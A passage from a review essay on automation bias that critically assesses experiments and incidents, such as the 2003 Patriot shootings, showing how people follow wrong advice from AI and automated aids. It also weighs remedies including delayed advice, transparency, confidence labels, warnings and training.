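| Suggested grade | Average error, colleague's label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The 0.30-point difference for harsh grades, which Goulas and colleagues report as a 22% increase, is fairly small next to the 1.38-point error teachers made when they thought the grade came from a colleague. Much of the influence of a wrong suggestion may therefore have nothing to do with automation. But the experiment had no condition without a suggested grade, so it isn't certain how much of the 1.38 points the suggestion caused.

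The AI label had no significant effect for lenient grades. The confidence interval includes an increase of 0.30, so that result alone doesn't show that teachers treat lenient AI grades differently from harsh ones. Goulas and colleagues do report a significant difference between harsh and lenient grades in a combined analysis.

The paper attributes the result for harsh grades mainly to the teachers' belief that the AI was competent, which by its calculation accounts for 73% of the effect. This explanation is less convincing, because the paper reports that an AI label went with higher perceived ability but also that teachers rated human graders as more able in both the harsh and the lenient case. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

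The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but the results give no reason to expect people who are comfortable with AI to be better at catching its mistakes.

### What expertise changes

Experts should accept fewer wrong recommendations than novices even if they trust the aid equally, because their own evidence is better. Given a cue that is right 85% of the time, the ideal observer described earlier should override 11% of wrong cues if its unaided accuracy is 69%, and 55% if its unaided accuracy is 84%. These figures don't apply directly to the radiologists' task, which had more than two possible answers. But greater skill at reading mammograms could entirely explain a difference as large as the one Dratsch and colleagues found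 between inexperienced and very experienced readers, with no difference in attitude to AI.

Experts may also be more confident in overruling an aid, sometimes too confident. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts, including physicians, tend to distrust algorithms the most. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own when it wasn't.

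Radiologists can give AI too little weight, as they do in one experiment, and still follow its errors, as they do in others. An observer who would be right 69% of the time alone, and who gives the 85% reliable cue only half the weight it deserves, still follows about 64% of its wrong recommendations. The same observer also rejects good advice that would have helped.

Experience with a particular aid can instead increase reliance on it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, drawing on the 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, describes conflicting evidence. Clinicians rely on technology less as they gain confidence in their own decisions, but familiarity with it can also lead them to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 simulator study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced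 ones, perhaps because they had had more time to learn that the absence of an alert usually means there is no problem.

Years of experience may therefore be a poor guide, because they combine skill at the task with exposure to the aid. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found no significant difference in average error between radiologists with low and high experience of AI (0.05 and 0.06). But the errors had a standard deviation of more than 0.8, so the averages must have been small because overdiagnoses and underdiagnoses cancelled out. A group that made many errors in both directions could have the same average as one that made hardly any.

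Some experiments with experts have found no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of AI systems that support data analysis, many of which explain their recommendations. Even among systems that suggest one answer for the user to accept or reject, results differed on whether experts in the field showed the bias. They think differences between tasks may explain such contradictions, and they criticise researchers for using tasks without a realistic context and for testing too few of the intended users. This is a reason to doubt that results from artificial tasks carry over to experts at work, though it doesn't show that the bias is always weaker there.

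They also report that overloaded users sometimes accept whatever the AI recommends and sometimes stop using it, and that nobody yet understands why. So it is uncertain whether a higher workload makes professionals more or less likely to rely on AI.

### Where the 26% figure comes from

Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review pooled studies of clinical decision support and estimated that wrong advice increases wrong decisions by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). People often quote this figure for the size of automation bias in medicine.

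The 26% is a relative increase, not the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians follow. If clinicians would make the wrong decision in 20% of cases without the system, a 26% increase would bring that to about 25% with wrong advice, a rise of five percentage points.

The ratio varies by task. It was 3 in the 1992 checklist study, about 6 in the life-support simulation and about 21 for simple cases in the prescribing experiment. It depends heavily on how often people are wrong without the aid, because a group that rarely errs can show a much larger relative increase. The 2012 figure also predates AI systems that give advice in fluent prose.

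### The Patriot shootings

Outside experiments, operators also have long experience with a system, face serious consequences and work under real deadlines. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues present the shootings as cases in which automation bias was implicated.

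The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

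The board found several contributing factors. The criteria for classifying something as a missile were broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew's training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them. The board also thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

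This is less clearly a commission error than it first appears, because the crew's main independent check, the request for identification, seemed to confirm the system's classification. Jovchevski and colleagues add that operators followed the system's classifications even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. That was a reason for caution, but a crew that knows a system sometimes fails still can't tell from that alone whether it has failed this time.

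An inquiry can't determine how much automation bias contributed to such an accident. An experimenter could give some crews better training, others better displays and others more time, then compare how often each group fires, but the board had only one crew, which faced all the problems at once. If working identification equipment, a fuller picture of the airspace or another minute would each have prevented the shot, then each failure was necessary for the accident, and there is no sensible way to divide the blame among them. Interviews may not help much either, since pilots in simulators have remembered confirming signals that were never there.

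Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors may not count as automation bias when an operator has an unreasonable workload, even if contrary evidence was present. This is fair as a judgment about blame, because a crew with no time to check has not been negligent. But researchers who used this definition could not count the most overloaded operators as showing the bias, so they could not find out whether extreme workload makes it worse.

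Comparing organisations can suggest how training and procedures affect automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of its AEGIS combat system. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, and that efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed, although accidents remain possible, especially when people are under stress. But the Army and the Navy differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of stress or workload.

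Inquiries also follow disasters, so they usually leave out cases where a crew correctly rejected a false classification. Accident records therefore can't be used to estimate how often crews accept wrong cues. Military organisations could estimate this rate by logging every classification that later proved wrong, what the crew did, and how busy they were.

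## What reduces the error when there is little time to check?

A useful remedy for automation bias makes people accept wrong advice less often without making them reject correct advice much more often. It also has to work when they have only seconds to decide. Researchers have tried many remedies but have rarely tested them under a deadline.

When an aid is usually right, rejecting slightly more of its right advice can cancel the benefit of rejecting much more of its wrong advice. Suppose an aid for a two-choice task is right 92.5% of the time, and a remedy lowers the share of wrong advice people accept by 12 percentage points. If it also lowers the share of right advice they accept by one point, they make about as many mistakes as before.

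### Advice that comes late or only on request

People who see the evidence before the advice can form their own view. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, using pairs of photographs of either the same man or two different men. Participants had no time limit, and the advice came from a real face-recognition program that was right 92.5% of the time.

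In one experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces. They saw the program's verdict automatically on half the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half, which they did only 26.5% of the time. With advice on request, they did slightly worse when the program was right and perhaps slightly better when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. When people asked for the verdict, they agreed with it more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked about the faces that confused them. Advice on request therefore exposed people to fewer wrong verdicts, but it didn't make them better at rejecting the ones they saw.

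Nair, Gressel and colleagues (2025), in *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?*, report a more favourable result from a large randomised experiment, in which people who received AI help only on request were less likely to be misled than people who received it unasked. The face-matching results suggest that this protection may have a drawback, because people who don't ask for help also miss correct advice.

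In another of their experiments, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people judge 40 pairs in each of three ways: without advice, with the verdict beside the faces, or by answering first and seeing the verdict only if it contradicted them. The published percentages give these approximate counts of wrong final answers:

| | Verdict beside the faces | Verdict only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Program wrong (258 decisions) | 73 | 97 |
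| Program right (3,182 decisions) | 192 | 138 |
| Right overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Both kinds of advice beat having none, and the small overall difference between them was not significant. But when the program was wrong, people made significantly more errors if they had answered first. In 66 of the 97 cases, their first answer matched the program's wrong answer, so no warning appeared. In the other 31, they gave up a right answer.

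Kokje and colleagues' results don't support the idea that answering before seeing the advice protects people. They interpret the delayed advice as reducing automation bias, because people followed wrong verdicts less often when they saw them after answering. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those people had all started out right, while those who saw a wrong verdict beside the faces included some who would have been wrong anyway. If about 66 errors would have occurred without advice in either condition, the wrong verdicts added 31 errors when they contradicted an answer already given and, by a rough estimate, seven when they appeared with the faces.

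Answering first didn't protect participants in the time-pressure study of face matching either. Late advice improved overall performance in luggage screening, and drone operators resisted wrong cues somewhat better when the cues came late. But neither result isolates the effect of answering first.

Showing the verdict only after a disagreement is attractive for busy operators because it interrupted people on only about 15% of pairs, but those are the pairs that need the most thought. People doing the drone task in low light without AI advice took about 1.4 seconds to answer, which would leave about a second of the time limit to consider a contradiction.

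### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists do a similar job. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied it to AI advice in a nutrition task. Their designs, which included giving advice only on request, reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. They combined the results for several designs, though, so it is hard to tell which ones worked. The designs that reduced over-reliance most also tended to annoy people.

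Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth clicked to proceed.

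People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and significantly fewer than people who answered the "what if" question. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence that looking for assumptions reduces over-reliance. The assumptions group also had the lowest rate of wrongly rejecting sound drafts, though this difference could be due to chance. A later statistical model in the paper reverses both the accuracy ranking and the results for tasks with and without errors, so Ghosh and colleagues may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers.

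Participants preferred the "what if" question, so a designer who chose by popularity would probably have picked the worse prompt. The prompts did not significantly change how demanding participants found the work, but they had no urgent deadline. A drone operator would use up the whole two and a half seconds reading a question and choosing an answer.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that reflective questions from the AI made people more likely to follow its right suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones. However, people always used the AI without questions first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

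### Showing the aid's reasoning

If an aid displays its reasoning, people may be able to spot a mistake without repeating all the work. In the vehicle-selection task, Tatasciore and colleagues compared a basic display with a more transparent one that showed how the aid had scored each vehicle. The transparent display contained clues to the aid's errors. For example, if the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph.

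With the transparent display, the 131 students accepted more correct advice, decided faster and found the work less demanding. They did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, even though they saw 25 wrong recommendations with each display.

The most direct evidence about deadlines comes from Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Transparency improved people's decisions but didn't fully offset the effect of having less time. The improvement again came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice.

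The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows a similar pattern without a deadline. The fullest display raised agreement with right and wrong advice by similar amounts. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the cars, people made about five more correct decisions per 100. With an AI that was right only half the time, nearly all of that gain would disappear.

### Why explanations can backfire

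Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied that less favourable situation. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, and gave them AI advice that was wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw an explanation of how much each feature of the car, such as its age, influenced the advice.

On average, people changed a right answer to a wrong one (a negative consultation) once in the 12 decisions, and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to see it as more competent and more responsible for the decision, and both views were associated with more negative consultations. But among people with similar views on competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent had fewer negative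 consultations.

An explanation might therefore give people information that could expose a mistake, but also make the AI seem competent. Someone who reads that a car's low mileage raised its estimated value may find this sensible and stop looking for a reason to disagree.

The evidence for this account is weaker than it sounds, because Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured trust and responsibility after the 12 decisions, when people who had followed the AI may have wanted to justify doing so. The published correlation implies that people with explanations made about 0.3 more negative consultations than people without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .14). The experiment therefore shows a plausible way for explanations to backfire, but it doesn't show that they did.

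Making people decide before they see an AI's recommendation may not prevent automation bias. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people assessed candidates before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Showing them the AI's reasoning increased their trust but led them to rely less on knowledge that only they had.

### Showing how confident the aid is

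Confidence labels gave the students in the vehicle task no overall benefit, possibly because the students had time to check every recommendation. The aid was right 90% of the time when "highly" confident and 60% of the time when "somewhat" confident, and the two labels were equally common. In 100 missions, it would therefore make about five errors when highly confident and about 20 when somewhat confident. An operator who could check only 50 recommendations could catch up to 20 errors by checking the "somewhat" confident ones, compared with 12 or 13 by choosing at random.

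Someone with no time to check anything would gain nothing from these labels, since advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than guessing. The labels would help if low confidence meant that the advice was usually wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who rejected all of it would reject three wrong recommendations for every correct one. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, and some reported rejecting low-confidence advice as a rule.

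Some earlier studies of graded alarms also found a benefit, and their participants had a second task. This fits the idea that confidence information helps most when people have to choose what to check. To test this, researchers would need to give people confidence labels with and without a second task and count how many wrong recommendations they accept. If an aid assigned high confidence to a wrong recommendation, as it might when an enemy has disguised a vehicle, the label would lead operators to check the wrong items.

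### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes almost no time during the task because people read it beforehand. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people diagnose a fictional disease from images of dark and light cells. The right answer depended on which colour was more common. An AI label above each image was wrong on ten of the 60 images, always those with the same mix, 60% of one colour and 40% of the other.

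The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer on those ten images.

| Experiment | Information about errors | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| 1 (same students) | "80% correct" | 20% | 29% | not tested |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | about 17% | about 30% | not tested |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

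In the first experiment, only the "20% wrong" message significantly reduced errors compared with no information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of the "80% correct" message, so it is uncertain whether stating the error rate works better than stating the success rate. The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on, although the data from the third are compatible with a reduction of up to about 15 percentage points.

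The third experiment is the most informative because it included a group without AI. That group made errors on only 4% of the critical images, so the wrong labels caused most of the errors in the two groups with AI, including the one that had read the warning. The warning didn't seem to make people less accurate on images where the AI was right.

The warning may also have reduced errors after Vicente and Matute switched the AI off, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant. People who had not been warned still made the AI's characteristic mistake on 24% of the relevant images, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used the AI.

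### Whether a second person helps

Skitka, Mosier and their co-workers found that pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. A later simulator study by the same group, with professional pilots, also found no clear advantage for two-person crews, although airlines put two pilots in a cockpit partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes.

This would be surprising if the second person checked independently. Students who worked alone in the 1999 flight study followed 65% of the wrong instructions. If two such students decided independently and either could stop the other, they would follow only about 42% (0.65 × 0.65). Pairs lose that advantage if both members look at the same message first, or if each assumes the other has checked. The second student in each pair also had another task to do.

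A partner who hadn't seen the aid's message would be more independent. In the 1999 study, students without an aid got nearly 99% of the critical events right, so one such partner could have caught most of the errors. The simulated drone teams had no such partner because every operator saw the same reticle. This arrangement would take a second person's time, and the pair would still need a quick way to settle disagreements.

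A second opinion can also come from someone outside the team. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), 336 people judged the sentiment of short texts with an AI's advice and could ask for another person's opinion. Those who asked may have accepted wrong AI advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. Disagreement may be a more useful warning when it is rare. But people chose whether to ask, so those who did may already have been more careful.

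### Training and experience of failure

Skitka and Mosier's crew experiment also compared different instructions, including training about automation bias and the errors it causes. Accounts of the experiment differ on which errors the training reduced. In their own published summary, which should settle the matter, the researchers report that it reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

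That result makes sense because a wrong instruction gives people something specific to check, so they can apply what they learned when the message appears. An omission error begins with no message, so people have to remember to keep looking.

Seeing an aid fail in one way also seems to help people catch only that kind of failure. In the life-support experiments, students whose aid had failed to announce faults got better at noticing unannounced faults but not at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Students who had already seen one wrong diagnosis rarely accepted another. Trainers should therefore show operators the kinds of failure they need to catch.

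The benefit in the life-support task came with more thorough checking, which takes time. People who learn to open every reading may not have time to do so when faults arrive every few seconds. They may also become too distrustful of the system. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed its advice less, and note that a bad first impression can make people reluctant to use a good system.

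General instruction in how to evaluate AI output wasn't enough to protect the doctors who consulted a chatbot, though it may have helped them.

### Accountability and higher stakes

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The group's 1998 attempt to make airline pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect. Professional pilots may already feel responsible for the flight, so an instruction might have less effect on them.

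Financial incentives have had mixed results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and were more likely to override it, which made them more accurate when the advice was wrong. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer to decide when the stakes were higher, and they may have followed wrong advice more often. This increase was not significant on the main measure, though a further analysis supported it.

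Higher stakes encourage people to try harder, but effort helps only if they can tell good advice from bad. Someone who can't may decide that following the AI's recommendation is the careful choice. A workplace can make this worse if it punishes employees for overruling a system that turns out to be right but not for following one that turns out to be wrong. A tight deadline may also prevent people who feel accountable from acting on that feeling, since an operator with two seconds would not have time for the extra deliberation in *Raising the Stakes*.

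### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, and can disregard or override the output. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a military version of the drone task.

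Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for many uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Knowing that an AI makes mistakes has not, by itself, reliably stopped people from following its wrong advice. In the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, students who received no information about the AI's errors estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice the most. In the third experiment, about 85% of the people who had read the warning said afterwards that they had noticed the AI making mistakes, but they still gave the wrong answer on about a third of the images it got wrong.
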